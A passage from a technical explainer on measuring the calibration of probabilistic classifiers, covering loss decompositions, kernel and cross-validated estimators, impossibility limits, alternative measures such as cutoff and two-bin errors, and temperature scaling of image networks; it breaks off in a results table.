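The first term is the squared gap between the prediction and the true probability. The second depends only on how uncertain the event is, and it remains even if the prediction equals the true probability. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that the penalty for a wrong prediction depends only on the size of the gap. An error of 0.1 in either direction adds 0.01 to the expected score, whatever the true probability is.

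Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to events that happen 70 per cent of the time. Its expected Brier score is 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. Changing the prediction to 0.7 lowers the score to 0.21, and the difference of 0.04 is the squared gap between 0.9 and 0.7.

The same change lowers the expected log loss from 0.765 to 0.611, using natural logarithms. The difference of 0.154 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and the predicted probabilities, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It depends on the probabilities themselves, not only on the size of the gap between them. A prediction of 0.5 is also wrong by 0.2 and has the same excess Brier score of 0.04, but its excess log loss is only 0.082. The log loss is especially high for confident mistakes, and it is infinite if a model gives a probability of zero to something that happens.

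### Splitting a model's loss in two

A real model makes many different predictions, and there may be more than two classes. Let ℓ(p, q) be the expected loss of predicting the probabilities p when the classes occur with frequencies q. Write f(X) for the model's prediction and C for the true class frequencies among all cases that receive it. The split then takes three steps:

1. Take all cases with the same prediction p. Their average loss is ℓ(p, C).
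2. Subtract and add ℓ(C, C), the loss from predicting the true frequencies: ℓ(p, C) = [ℓ(p, C) − ℓ(C, C)] + ℓ(C, C).
3. Average both parts over all predictions.

The part in brackets is never negative, because the loss is proper. Its average is the calibration error that belongs to this loss. The average of the other part is the refinement error, the loss that remains after perfect recalibration. For the two usual losses, the parts are:

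| Loss | Calibration part for one prediction | Remaining part |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, summed over classes | Σ (p_i − C_i)² | Σ C_i(1 − C_i) |
| Log loss | Σ C_i log(C_i / p_i), the KL divergence | −Σ C_i log C_i, the entropy |

With two classes, summing over classes doubles the Brier score, so the model in the example would score 0.50 instead of 0.25. Papers use both conventions.

Sanders split the Brier score this way in 1963, and Bröcker extended the result to all proper scores in 2009. Researchers call the calibration errors that arise from such a split "proper calibration errors". Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, restate the split in terms of recalibration:

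calibration error = loss of the model − lowest loss that any recalibration can reach.

Here a recalibration is any function that takes the model's prediction and returns a new one. The best such function returns C. A recalibration has no access to the original input, so it cannot distinguish cases that received the same prediction.

The earlier rain example illustrates this restriction. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.1 on half of the days and 0.5 on the others. A forecaster who always announces 0.3 is perfectly calibrated and has an expected Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which recalibration cannot reduce. A forecaster who knew each day's chance would score (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. This is the irreducible loss, which no forecast can avoid. The first forecaster's other 0.04 is the grouping loss, which comes from giving the same forecast to days with different chances.

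Murphy's version of the split, from 1973, has three terms and applies to binned data. In the notation of the binned ECE, with acc for the overall accuracy, *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives it as

Brier score = Σ_k (n_k/n)(conf_k − acc_k)² − Σ_k (n_k/n)(acc_k − acc)² + acc(1 − acc).

The three terms measure calibration, resolution (how much the bins differ in accuracy) and the overall uncertainty of the outcome. The equation is exact if all predictions in a bin are equal. For the table of 1,000 cases used to compute the binned ECE, it gives 0.0046 − 0.0156 + 0.1744 = 0.1634. Miscalibration accounts for less than 3 per cent of this score, although confidence and accuracy differ by 6.6 percentage points on average. The calibration term is the squared version of the binned ECE, so it is also inflated by chance gaps between confidence and accuracy and lowered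 by errors that cancel within a bin.

### Why a better score does not show better calibration

Suppose a second forecaster in the same town announces 0.2 on the days with a chance of 0.1, and 0.6 on the days with a chance of 0.5. Every forecast is too high by 0.1, yet the expected Brier score is 0.01 + 0.17 = 0.18. This is better than the perfectly calibrated colleague's 0.21, only because the second forecaster distinguishes the two kinds of day.

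Comparing scores from different datasets is even less informative, because the score depends strongly on how uncertain the outcomes are. Hoessly simulated perfect predictions for 1,000 cases whose true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the median Brier score was 0.167. Predictions that were too high by 0.1 scored much better, with a median of 0.064, on another set of true risks, labelled "Osteo prediction".

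The effect of miscalibration can also be smaller than chance variation. Perfect predictions for the "Osteo" risks had a median score of 0.054, only 0.01 below that of the biased predictions. With 300 cases, 95 per cent of the scores for perfect predictions lay between 0.037 and 0.074. If two models were scored on separate samples of this size, the worse model could easily get the better score.

The two parts of the loss can also move in opposite directions during training. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration error and refinement error reached their minimums at different times, so the point with the lowest total loss minimized neither. In a typical case they describe, the network already separates the training images well, and further training makes it very confident. It then becomes overconfident on new images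 even while it is still learning to distinguish the classes.

Their remedy is to stop training where the loss after temperature scaling is lowest, and then recalibrate. On three image datasets, this gave a lower test log loss than stopping where the ordinary loss was lowest and then recalibrating. On tables of mixed data, it helped for most large datasets, but the results for small or easy ones were noisy.

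A drop in the score means better calibration if the refinement error stays the same. Temperature scaling keeps it the same because it changes the probabilities without merging any two different predictions, so any reduction in expected loss comes entirely from better calibration. Comparing a model's loss before and after recalibration is therefore the basis for estimating its calibration error.

### Estimating the true frequencies with a kernel

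The difficulty is that nobody knows C, the true frequencies at each prediction. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, estimate it without fixed bins, by averaging the labels of test cases with similar predictions:

Ĉ(p) = Σ_j k(p, p_j) y_j / Σ_j k(p, p_j).

Here p_j is the prediction for test case j, and y_j is its true class, again coded as a vector. The kernel k gives more weight to cases whose predictions are close to p. Binning is the special case where the weight is 1 for predictions in the same bin as p and 0 for all others. Popordanoska and colleagues instead use a Dirichlet kernel, a smooth function defined only on vectors of probabilities. The estimate of C then goes into the formula for the calibration part of the loss.

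The method is designed to estimate any proper calibration error, including the KL version, for which no general estimator existed before. In theory it covers canonical calibration, but the experiments measured only class-wise calibration, so they do not show how well it works on whole probability vectors with many classes.

One version of the estimator computes the remaining loss from Ĉ and subtracts it from the model's measured loss. To compute Ĉ for a test case, it leaves out that case's label. Otherwise, a very narrow kernel would return the label, and the estimated calibration error would equal the model's entire Brier score.

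"Asymptotically unbiased" means that the estimator's bias approaches zero as the number of test cases n grows, so the estimate for any particular test set may still be biased. Popordanoska and colleagues derive that the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the random error in proportion to 1/√n. With ten times as many cases, the bias would fall to about a tenth and the random error to about a third.

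How far this holds in practice depends on the bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. In the earlier example of cancellation, the predictions were 0.45 and 0.55 and the true rates were 0.05 and 0.95. A very wide kernel averages over both groups and estimates a rate near 0.5 for each, which gives a squared calibration error of about 0.0025 instead of 0.16. A very narrow kernel can overestimate the error. If nearly all the weight falls on one neighbouring case, Ĉ is close to 0 or 1. For a perfectly calibrated model that always predicts 0.7, the estimated squared error would then average 0.21 instead of zero.

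The derivation of the 1/n rate contains no term for the bandwidth. If the bandwidth stays fixed, the estimate generally converges to the error of a smoothed calibration curve, just as an estimate with fixed bins converges to a binned error. If the bandwidth shrinks as the data grow, each average uses a smaller share of the cases, so its noise falls more slowly than in the derivation. The rate therefore describes how sampling error falls at a fixed bandwidth better than it describes how the total error falls.

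Popordanoska and colleagues chose the bandwidth partly by a likelihood criterion and partly by looking at the resulting density, and typically used values between 0.0001 and 0.01. The criterion measures how well the kernel describes the distribution of the predictions, but the calibration error requires a kernel that predicts the labels well.

They tested the estimator on simulated predictions with a known error, where the Dirichlet kernel was more accurate than binning and the bias shrank as the sample grew. They then used it to compare temperature scaling and isotonic regression on six image networks. The better method depended on the loss. For the VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, isotonic regression cut the squared calibration error by 42 per cent and temperature scaling by 20 per cent. For a PreResNet164 on the same images, temperature scaling cut the KL calibration error by 42 per cent and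 isotonic regression by 24 per cent.

On CIFAR-100, isotonic regression lowered the squared error of all six networks but raised the KL error of five, by 12 to 26 per cent. A likely reason is that isotonic regression can return probabilities at or very near zero, where the log loss is extremely sensitive. Which method calibrates better can therefore depend on the loss, so any comparison needs to specify which loss was used.

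Popordanoska and colleagues acknowledge two other limits of the estimator. It compares every test case with every other, so 10,000 cases require about 100 million comparisons. It also remains biased in finite samples, and Popordanoska and colleagues had no general method for correcting this.

### Measuring the gain on held-out cases

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *A Variational Estimator for L_p Calibration Errors*, avoid the upward bias by fitting and measuring on different cases. Their estimator, V-ECE, works as follows:

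1. Divide the test cases at random into equal parts, called folds. The default is five.
2. Set one fold aside. On the other four, fit a recalibrator, a function that predicts the true class from the model's output alone. Any classification algorithm can serve.
3. Apply the recalibrator to the fold set aside, and subtract the loss of the recalibrated predictions from the loss of the original ones.
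4. Repeat this for each fold and average the results.

With the Brier score, this average estimates the squared calibration error. With the log loss, it estimates the KL version.

If the gain is measured on the cases used to fit the recalibrator, fitting noise counts as a gain. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model predicts 0.7 for 20 cases, and the event happens in 16 of them. A recalibrator fitted to these cases returns 0.8 and lowers their Brier score by 0.01, which looks like a calibration error. On new cases the true rate is still 0.7, so the same change raises the expected Brier score by 0.01. The gain measured on new cases is therefore −0.01 on average, which does not falsely suggest miscalibration.

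More generally, if the model predicts p, the true rate is C and the recalibrator returns g, the expected gain in the Brier score is

(p − C)² − (g − C)².

The first term is the squared calibration error at that prediction, and the second can only reduce the gain. For the model that predicts 0.9 when the true rate is 0.7, the expected gain is 0.04 with a perfect recalibrator, 0.03 with one that returns 0.8, and −0.05 with one that returns 0.4. A poor recalibrator can therefore make the expected estimate too low, but not higher than the true error. The same argument holds for every proper score, because no function of the predictions has a lower expected loss than C.

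This guarantee holds on average over many samples, so a single estimate can still be too high by chance. It also holds only if the recalibrator doesn't depend on the labels used to measure the gain. If a tester tries ten recalibrators on one test set and reports the largest estimate, the guarantee no longer applies, because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

V-ECE replaces a negative final result with zero. Because the true error cannot be negative, this never makes an estimate less accurate or turns an underestimate into an overestimate. However, it slightly weakens the guarantee, because the average estimate can now exceed the true error by an amount comparable to the sampling noise. Berta, Braun and colleagues apply this replacement only to the combined result, because applying it in each fold would discard the negative values that balance the positive ones.

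The guarantee also lets us choose a recalibrator without knowing the true calibration error, since the one that gives larger estimates on average across many datasets comes closer to that error. Among the candidates tested on real labels, WS-CatBoost ranked best on average for every kind of calibration error. It applies temperature scaling, then corrects the result with an ensemble of decision trees. On a laptop, it takes about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 cases with two classes and 2.6 seconds with more. It is the default in V-ECE.

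### The absolute error needs only the direction

Most published calibration errors average absolute gaps, and no fixed proper score corresponds to that average. When a gap is small, the excess loss under a single smooth score grows with the square of the gap rather than in proportion to it. Berta, Braun and colleagues solve this by using a different proper score for each prediction.

With two classes, if the recalibrator returns a value above the model's prediction p, the held-out case contributes y − p. If the value is below p, the case contributes p − y. The estimate is the average of these contributions.

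For the prediction of 0.9 with a true rate of 0.7, any recalibrated value below 0.9 leads to a contribution of 0.9 − y. Since y averages 0.7, the contribution averages 0.20, which is exactly the absolute gap. The recalibrator only has to find out whether the model's probability is too high or too low. The squared error depends on the value itself, as this comparison shows:

| Recalibrated value | Expected estimate of squared error (true value 0.04) | Expected estimate of absolute error (true value 0.20) |
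|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.0225 | −0.20 |
| 0.89 | 0.0039 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.0300 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.0400 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | −0.0500 | 0.20 |

Getting the direction of the gap wrong at a prediction reduces that prediction's contribution by twice the gap, because the contribution changes from positive to negative. Such mistakes are most likely where the model is almost calibrated, but the gap there is small, so they have little effect on the estimate. Even a crude recalibrator can therefore give a good estimate of the absolute error.

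The signs also let V-ECE separate overconfidence from underconfidence. With two classes, it averages the contributions from predictions that the recalibrator marks as overconfident separately from those of the rest, and the two results add up to the absolute calibration error.

### Testing V-ECE against a known error

Like Roelofs and colleagues, Berta, Braun and colleagues tested their estimator on partly artificial data with a known calibration error. They started from 22 datasets with two classes and 21 with between 3 and 26 classes, all consisting of tables of data. Eight types of model, including neural networks, linear models and tree ensembles, made predictions for each dataset, which gave 176 binary and 168 multiclass classifiers. For each classifier, they constructed a known error in three steps:

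1. On data separate from the test set, fit TabICLv2, a neural network for tabular data, to predict the real labels from the classifier's output.
2. Apply it to the classifier's test predictions and treat the resulting probabilities as the true class frequencies. The calibration error follows directly from these and the classifier's predictions.
3. Discard the real test labels and draw new ones at random from those frequencies. Do this three times to obtain three test sets with the same true error.

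None of the estimators uses TabICLv2, so the constructed truth does not favour any of them by design. The test sets had between 915 and 10,177 cases. The comparison covered 17 estimators on the binary classifiers and 5 on the multiclass ones. These included binned and kernel estimators, methods that measure the recalibration gain on the cases used for fitting, and V-ECE with various recalibrators.

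The direction of the errors matched the theory. For the binary absolute error, the main text reports that most estimators fitted on the test points were too high on 69 to 98 per cent of the draws, compared with 13 to 34 per cent for the V-ECE variants. The results table in the appendix gives 6 to 27 per cent for the V-ECE variants, so the exact rates are uncertain, but in both places these variants were too high much less often than most of the estimators fitted on the test points.

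The kernel estimator's values were far too high. The benchmark used a 2022 predecessor of Popordanoska and colleagues' method, which used the same kernel average and chose the bandwidth automatically. On multiclass models, it overestimated the error on 99 per cent of the draws, according to the main text. When Berta, Braun and colleagues kept the kernel average but measured the gain in loss instead of the distance, the estimates fell well below the truth, with a median of half the true value for the absolute error. The kernel average was therefore too noisy to measure distances directly and not accurate enough to recover the full gain.

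V-ECE recovered absolute errors much better than squared ones. According to the main text, the median estimate was 84 per cent of the true value for the binary absolute error and 72 per cent for the multiclass one. For squared errors, it was 37 per cent in the binary case and 30 per cent in the multiclass case. The appendix table instead gives 48 and 34 per cent for the squared errors.

This difference follows from the formula for the expected gain. The median absolute error of the binary classifiers was 0.012, and a gap of that size gives a squared error of 0.000144. A recalibrator that misses the true rate by 0.01 loses 0.0001 of this, or about 70 per cent. It still recovers the whole absolute error if its output is on the same side of the original prediction as the true rate.

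For multiclass models, the default V-ECE was the most accurate of the five estimators on every measure, by a statistically significant margin. The binary results were less clear. For the absolute error, a V-ECE variant with a three-parameter recalibrator was slightly better than the default, and the ordinary binned ECE with equal-mass bins was statistically tied with the default.

For the binary squared error, the paper's main text says that V-ECE is significantly more accurate than the debiased ECE, but the appendix table contradicts this. It shows no significant difference, with the debiased ECE slightly better on one measure. The median estimate in that table is 97 per cent of the true value for the debiased ECE and 48 per cent for V-ECE. The debiased ECE also takes a tiny fraction of the computing time, so the benchmark offers little reason to replace it for this one quantity.

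V-ECE ranked the eight models of each multiclass dataset better on average than the other estimators did, but for the binary absolute error, several estimators fitted on the test points ranked models better. Overestimation does little harm to a ranking if it affects all the models by a similar amount.

An estimate of zero is weak evidence of good calibration. For the binary squared error, V-ECE was negative before the adjustment on 189 of 528 draws, mostly because the true error was small compared with the noise. Berta, Braun and colleagues note that many of the binary classifiers were already well calibrated, so the binary results mainly describe the range where every estimator is least accurate.

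They also acknowledge that the constructed truth depends on TabICLv2. Estimation noise in TabICLv2 may make the artificial calibration curves rougher than real ones, and so harder for every estimator to recover. Miscalibration patterns may also differ for other types of model and data. All 43 datasets were tables, so the benchmark is only indirect evidence for classifiers of images, sound or text.

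## What no calibration estimate can guarantee, and how to choose a measure

Every practical estimate of the calibration error relies on some assumption about the calibration curve, for example that it changes little within a bin, that it never decreases, or that a recalibrator can learn it. An assumption is needed because, when a model's predictions vary continuously, any estimator with any number of test cases will give a badly wrong average estimate for some populations. Testers can either accept an assumption or measure a related quantity that they can estimate from a finite sample without one.

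### Two populations that look the same in any sample

Chatterjee and Barber state this limit for the squared calibration error, adapting a construction from a 2024 text on conformal prediction by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates. Suppose the predictions can take every value in some interval around c. Then, for any estimator and any sample size,

largest |average estimate − true error| over all populations ≥ c(1 − c)/2.

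At c = 0.5 the bound is 0.125. A constant gap of about 0.35 between prediction and outcome frequency would produce a squared error of that size.

The proof compares two populations in which all predictions lie very close to 0.5:

1. In the first population, an event with prediction p happens with probability p. The model is perfectly calibrated, so its error is 0.
2. To build the second population, draw a very long list of cases from the first, say a billion, and keep their outcomes. All new cases now come from this list. No two entries have the same prediction, so each prediction always goes with the same outcome, either 0 or 1. Every prediction is off by about 0.5, and the squared error is about 0.25.
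3. Draw 1,000 test cases from the list. The chance that any entry appears twice is at most about 1 in 2,000. Without repeats, nothing distinguishes this test set from one drawn from the first population.
4. Any estimator therefore has almost the same average in both populations. The true values are 0 and 0.25, so an average of 0.125 is the best compromise, and any other average is further off in one of the two.

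In the second population, the calibration curve jumps between 0 and 1 on too fine a scale for the test set to show. Collecting more cases does not remove the problem, because it recurs with a longer list. For the absolute calibration error, the same construction gives true values of 0 and 0.5, so the estimate's worst-case error is at least 0.25.

Chatterjee and Barber also propose a ranking estimator, which sorts the test cases by prediction and averages the products of neighbouring cases' errors. They prove that it converges to the true squared calibration error as the test set grows, for any fixed model and population. However, no sample size is large enough for all populations. In their example, the calibration curve repeatedly crosses the diagonal. With 10,000 cycles and 1,000 test cases, the estimate would average at most 0.5 per cent of the true value. Such curves are uncommon, but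 a test set cannot rule them out.

Recalibration is also subject to this limit. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) consider procedures that fit a model to n cases and guarantee a small calibration error with high probability, whatever the population. They prove that, where outcomes remain uncertain given the input, such a procedure must usually return a model whose outputs for most inputs take at most n² different values. With 1,000 cases, this bound allows a million values, but it rules out continuous outputs such as those of Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from old to new probabilities. Histogram binning can satisfy the bound because many cases share each of its outputs.

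### No unbiased estimate, even for a constant prediction

The two-population argument requires continuous predictions. *V-ECE* proves a different limit for a model that gives every case a probability of 0.5. If the event happens with probability θ, the model's absolute calibration error is |θ − 0.5|, and no estimator of this error is unbiased for every θ, whatever the sample size.

The reason is visible with two test cases. An estimator can report one value if neither event happens, another if one does and a third if both do. Call these values t₀, t₁ and t₂. The average estimate is

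t₀(1 − θ)² + 2t₁θ(1 − θ) + t₂θ².

The estimate is right on average at θ = 0, 0.5 and 1 only if its three values are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. Its average is then 2(θ − 0.5)², which gives 0.125 at θ = 0.75, where the true error is 0.25. With n cases, the average is always a polynomial in θ of degree at most n. The graph of |θ − 0.5| has a sharp corner at 0.5, which no polynomial has, so any estimate is biased for at least some θ.

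This bias can be small, because the plain estimate, the distance between the observed frequency and 0.5, is consistent. If the true rate is 0.5, it averages about 0.04 with 100 cases and 0.004 with 10,000. The squared error (θ − 0.5)² has no corner, and halving the three values above gives an unbiased estimate of it.

Those halved values equal the product (Y − 0.5)(Y′ − 0.5) for two independent outcomes Y and Y′, and Widmann and colleagues build their calibration measure from such products. Two of their three estimators are exactly unbiased, which does not contradict either limit because they estimate a different quantity. The squared calibration error is the average product of the errors of two independent cases with exactly the same prediction, and a test set almost never contains such a pair if the predictions vary continuously. Widmann and colleagues' kernel measure instead averages this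 product over all pairs, with a kernel that gives more weight to pairs with similar predictions. A test set contains many such pairs, so it can give an unbiased estimate of this average.

In the population drawn from a billion-entry list, the errors at neighbouring predictions have unrelated signs. The products of these errors cancel, so the kernel measure is close to zero even though every prediction is off by 0.5. *V-ECE* therefore classifies kernel measures as new metrics rather than as versions of the calibration error.

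### Testable and actionable measures

The calibration error cannot be reliably estimated without assumptions, so researchers have proposed substitutes. Rossellini and colleagues judge these substitutes by whether they are testable and actionable. A measure is testable if, for any population, a finite sample can reliably show whether its value is small, and actionable if a small value guarantees good decisions.

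If a false alarm incurs a loss of τ and a miss incurs a loss of 1 − τ, the best threshold for acting is τ, so a user who trusts the model acts when its prediction is at least τ. Rossellini and colleagues prove that no adjustment of the predictions could lower this user's average loss by more than the absolute calibration error, which makes that error actionable, although it is not testable.

**Distance from calibration**, which Błasiok and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the smallest average change to the predictions that would make the model perfectly calibrated. For two classes it is testable, and the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. It is never larger than the absolute calibration error, and Rossellini and colleagues give an example in which it is far smaller.

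Suppose an event happens in 75 per cent of cases, and a model predicts 0.74 whenever it will happen and 0.76 whenever it will not. Changing every prediction to 0.75 would make the model calibrated, so its distance from calibration is at most 0.01, but its absolute calibration error is 0.385. A user who acts when the prediction is above 0.75 would act only when the event will not happen, with an average loss of 0.375. Always acting, or never acting, would halve that loss. Distance from calibration is therefore not actionable, because a small distance does not guarantee that decisions based on the predictions will be good.

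**Smooth ECE** replaces bins with kernel smoothing and chooses the bandwidth automatically. *V-ECE* reports that Błasiok and Nakkiran designed it to be consistent with the distance from calibration and to produce a reliability diagram. It avoids arbitrary bin edges, but smoothing averages over nearby predictions such as 0.74 and 0.76, so a small value does not rule out the bad decision in the example. The similarly named smooth calibration error, an older measure, is the largest average of w(Z)(Y − Z), where Z is the prediction and w is any function with values between −1 and 1 that changes no faster than Z does.

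**Cutoff calibration error**, proposed by Rossellini and colleagues, uses intervals of predictions with sharp ends:

largest value, over all intervals I, of |E[(Y − Z) × 1{Z in I}]|.

The factor 1{Z in I} is 1 for predictions inside the interval and 0 outside it. In the table of 1,000 cases used earlier to compute the binned ECE, the four overconfident bins from 0.6 to 1 together contribute 0.061, more than any other run of adjacent bins. In the example with 0.74 and 0.76, an interval that contains only 0.74 gives 0.75 × 0.26 = 0.195, so the measure detects the problem.

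The cutoff error gives a weaker guarantee for decisions than the calibration error does. A monotone adjustment, one that never switches between rising and falling, could lower the average loss by at most twice the cutoff error. In the example, reversing the order of the two predictions would remove the entire loss of 0.375, just under the limit of 0.39. Adjustments that both rise and fall could reduce the loss by more, but Rossellini and colleagues consider these unrealistic, since nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20 and 50 per cent.

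They also ran 100 simulations in which a logistic regression, fitted to 500 cases, had the wrong functional form to varying degrees. At a threshold of 0.35, small calibration and cutoff errors went with small avoidable costs. The distance from calibration had a noisy and sometimes negligible relation to these costs.

The cutoff error is testable because its definition involves only averages over intervals, not the true frequency at each exact prediction. With probability 1 − δ, the estimate from n cases is within

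(20 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))/√n

of the true value for any population. This bound is loose. For 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05 the margin is 0.22, and reducing it to 0.02 would take about 1.3 million cases. The actual sampling error may be much smaller, but the formula does not certify a well-calibrated model at ordinary sample sizes.

The choice of measure also affects which recalibration methods have guarantees. Rossellini and colleagues prove that the cutoff error after isotonic regression falls in proportion to 1/√n for any population. Platt scaling has no such guarantee. In their counterexample, the model predicts 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 equally often, and Platt scaling leaves it miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

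### Truthfulness

A calibration measure can also give a forecaster a better score for reporting probabilities other than the true ones. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) defines a truthful measure as one whose expected value on a test set is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities.

Suppose the true probabilities of 1,000 events are all different, lie between 1/3 and 2/3, and average 0.5. A forecaster who reports them exactly makes each prediction only once, so the observed frequency at each prediction is 0 or 1, and the calibration error measured without bins is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always says 0.5 would have a measured error of about 0.013 on average. One who always says 0.51 is miscalibrated, but would still average only about 0.015.

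Binning does not remove this incentive. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing all predictions with their mean never raises the binned ECE, the smooth calibration error or the distance from calibration, whatever the outcomes. In the earlier table, giving every case the mean confidence lowers the binned ECE exactly as merging the bins did, although the predictions no longer distinguish between cases. The cutoff error has the same weakness, because the whole range from 0 to 1 is one of its intervals.

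The Brier score is truthful, but it does not approach zero for a calibrated model as the test set grows. Hartline and colleagues therefore constructed a new measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error:

1. Pick a boundary q at random between 0 and 1, and divide the predictions into those below q and the rest.
2. In each group, add up the differences between prediction and outcome, and square the sum.
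3. Add the two squares and divide by n².
4. Average the result over all values of q.

Its expected value on n cases is

(value with the true probabilities in place of the outcomes) + (1/n²) Σ p(1 − p),

where p is each case's true probability. The first part is zero for a truthful forecaster and never negative. The second is sampling noise, and the forecaster cannot influence it. If 100 events each have a probability of 0.7, for example, reporting 0.7 gives an expected value of 0.0021, and reporting 0.8 gives 0.0121.

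The ordinary squared binned ECE divides by the number of cases in each bin. Each additional occupied bin then adds noise, so a forecaster can lower the expected error by grouping the predictions into fewer bins. Without this division, the total noise stays the same however the predictions are grouped.

The two-bin error is also testable, and a computer can calculate it quickly after sorting the predictions. A version with absolute values instead of squares is always between two-thirds and six times the smooth calibration error. But a small two-bin error does not protect decisions made at a particular threshold. In the example with predictions of 0.74 and 0.76, only 2 per cent of the random boundaries separate the two groups, so the measure is about 0.0015, apart from sampling noise.

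### Calibrating the consequences when there are many classes

With many classes, even some testable measures become impractical. Hegazy and colleagues cite results showing that the number of cases needed to estimate the distance from calibration grows exponentially with the number of classes. Their alternative, **utility calibration**, measures only how well the model predicts the consequences for a particular user.

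The user specifies a utility between −1 and 1 for each combination of prediction and outcome. The predicted probabilities give an expected utility v for each case. For each interval of v, the measure averages the difference between actual and expected utility over the cases in that interval and multiplies the average by the share of all cases that fall there. Its value is the largest absolute result over all intervals. Each case has only one v, however many classes the model has.

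Suppose a car's classifier gives a road scene probabilities of 0.9 for no creature, 0 for a person and 0.1 for an animal. Driving on has a utility of 0 if the road is clear, −1 if a person is there and −0.2 if an animal is there, so the predicted expected utility is −0.02. If half of the creatures in such scenes are people, the true average is −0.06. A top-label test detects no error because the top-label confidence of 0.9 is correct. If half of all scenes receive this prediction, an interval containing only the predicted utility of −0.02 gives a utility calibration error of 0.02, which is half the gap of 0.04.

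Hegazy and colleagues prove a guarantee similar to the one for the cutoff error. If a user acts when v exceeds a threshold, no monotone adjustment of v can reduce the expected loss by more than twice the utility calibration error. This means that the user can recognize when the expected result is poor, but it does not make the decisions good.

Leaving the multiclass case aside except in the last row but one, the measures compare as follows:

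| Measure | Testable | Actionable at a threshold | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | no | yes, against any adjustment | no |
| Distance from calibration | yes | no | no |
| Smooth ECE | yes | no | no |
| Cutoff calibration error | yes | yes, against monotone adjustments | no |
| Utility calibration | yes, for a given utility | yes, against monotone adjustments | not shown |
| Averaged two-bin error | yes | no | yes |

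### How small an error a test set can reveal

Even for a testable measure, a small test set reveals only large errors. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, calculates this limit for forecasts of a continuous quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature. Each case is represented by the probability its forecast gave to values no higher than the one that occurred. If the forecasts are calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each of N equal bins holds about n/N of the n cases. The binned calibration error ε is the sum of the absolute differences between the bins' true shares and 1/N.

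For small errors, the strength of the signal is approximately

u = nε²/√(2N).

With the best possible test, the probability of a false alarm plus the worst-case probability of a miss is about 0.32 at u = 2 and 0.046 at u = 4. If R is the largest acceptable sum, the number of bins can be at most

n²ε⁴/(8z²),

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability R/2.

In Kipnis's worked case there are 5,000 forecasts, and the density of the numbers oscillates through 50 cycles, 20 per cent above and below the even level, which gives an error of 0.127. With R = 0.1, z is 1.645 and the limit is 303 bins. If the test used only 50 bins, each would cover a full cycle and the error would disappear. With far more than 303, each bin would hold too few cases to distinguish the pattern from chance. The limit is slightly too high, because 303 bins still average out about 4 per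 cent of the error and the formula applies to what remains.

If the error were half as large, the formula would allow only 18 bins, which would hide more than 90 per cent of a 50-cycle pattern. Keeping 303 bins would require 20,000 forecasts instead of 5,000.

These numbers do not apply directly to a classifier, because its outcomes follow a different distribution. But the number of cases that Kumar and colleagues derived for the debiased binned estimator depends on the number of bins and the error in the same way. For the smooth calibration error, Hartline and colleagues show that the smallest value a test can detect from n cases is proportional to 1/√n, and that no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

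### Choosing for the purpose

The averaged two-bin error is a good choice for comparing two models' probabilities for the same yes-or-no event on the same test cases. Its noise term depends only on the true probabilities, so this term cancels from the expected difference between the models. The bias of the binned ECE does not cancel, because it is larger for better-calibrated models. The two-bin error loses this advantage for top-label confidence, because the two models may choose different answers and so have different outcomes to predict. A constant forecast can do well on any calibration measure, so the comparison should include the Brier score or log loss. Held-out estimates such as V-ECE's are more suitable for reporting the absolute error in percentage points. They avoid the upward bias that comes from fitting and measuring on the same cases, although a single estimate can still be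 too high by chance.

A test for perfect calibration needs a measure that is zero only if the model is calibrated. The squared calibration error, which Chatterjee and Barber's ranking estimator approximates, has this property, and so does Widmann and colleagues' kernel measure with a suitable kernel, but the binned ECE does not. The tester can control the rate of false alarms without assuming anything about the curve, because perfect calibration determines the probability of every outcome. The tester can't control the rate of misses in the same way, because a model may have errors that are too small or too irregular for the test set to reveal. With a very large test set, the test may reject a model over an error too small to matter.

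When decisions depend on a threshold, the cutoff error is the best measure if the threshold is not yet known or differs between users. Because its formal margin is so wide, testers can judge an observed value by repeatedly simulating outcomes from the model's own probabilities and checking how large the cutoff error becomes by chance. If the threshold and the loss from each outcome are already fixed, it is simpler to measure the average loss on labelled cases and compare it with the average loss at other thresholds.

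An audit of a classifier with many classes should start from the consequences that matter, such as those of confusing a person with an animal, and check utility calibration for each. Hegazy and colleagues also define the worst case over a collection of utilities, but they find that rich collections allow only a weaker, interactive form of measurement. If nobody can specify the utilities, class-wise calibration errors are a reasonable default because they cover more than the top label.

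## How well calibrated image and language models are

Published calibration errors should be compared with the error that chance alone produces in a binned ECE. With K bins and n cases, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model is at most about √(K/(2πn)), whatever its accuracy. With 15 bins, this limit is 0.015 for 10,000 cases and 0.010 for 25,000, and an estimate below it may be mostly noise.

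### Overconfident image classifiers and temperature scaling

In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared the calibration of old and new networks using 15 equal-width bins. LeNet, a small network designed in the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.85 per cent on CIFAR-100. A ResNet with 110 layers classified the same images more accurately, but its ECE was 16.53 per cent. The table gives some of their results in per cent. The first four rows are for images and the last two are for news articles. The last column gives the limit from the formula above.

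| Test set | Cases | Network | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling | Chance limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.5 |
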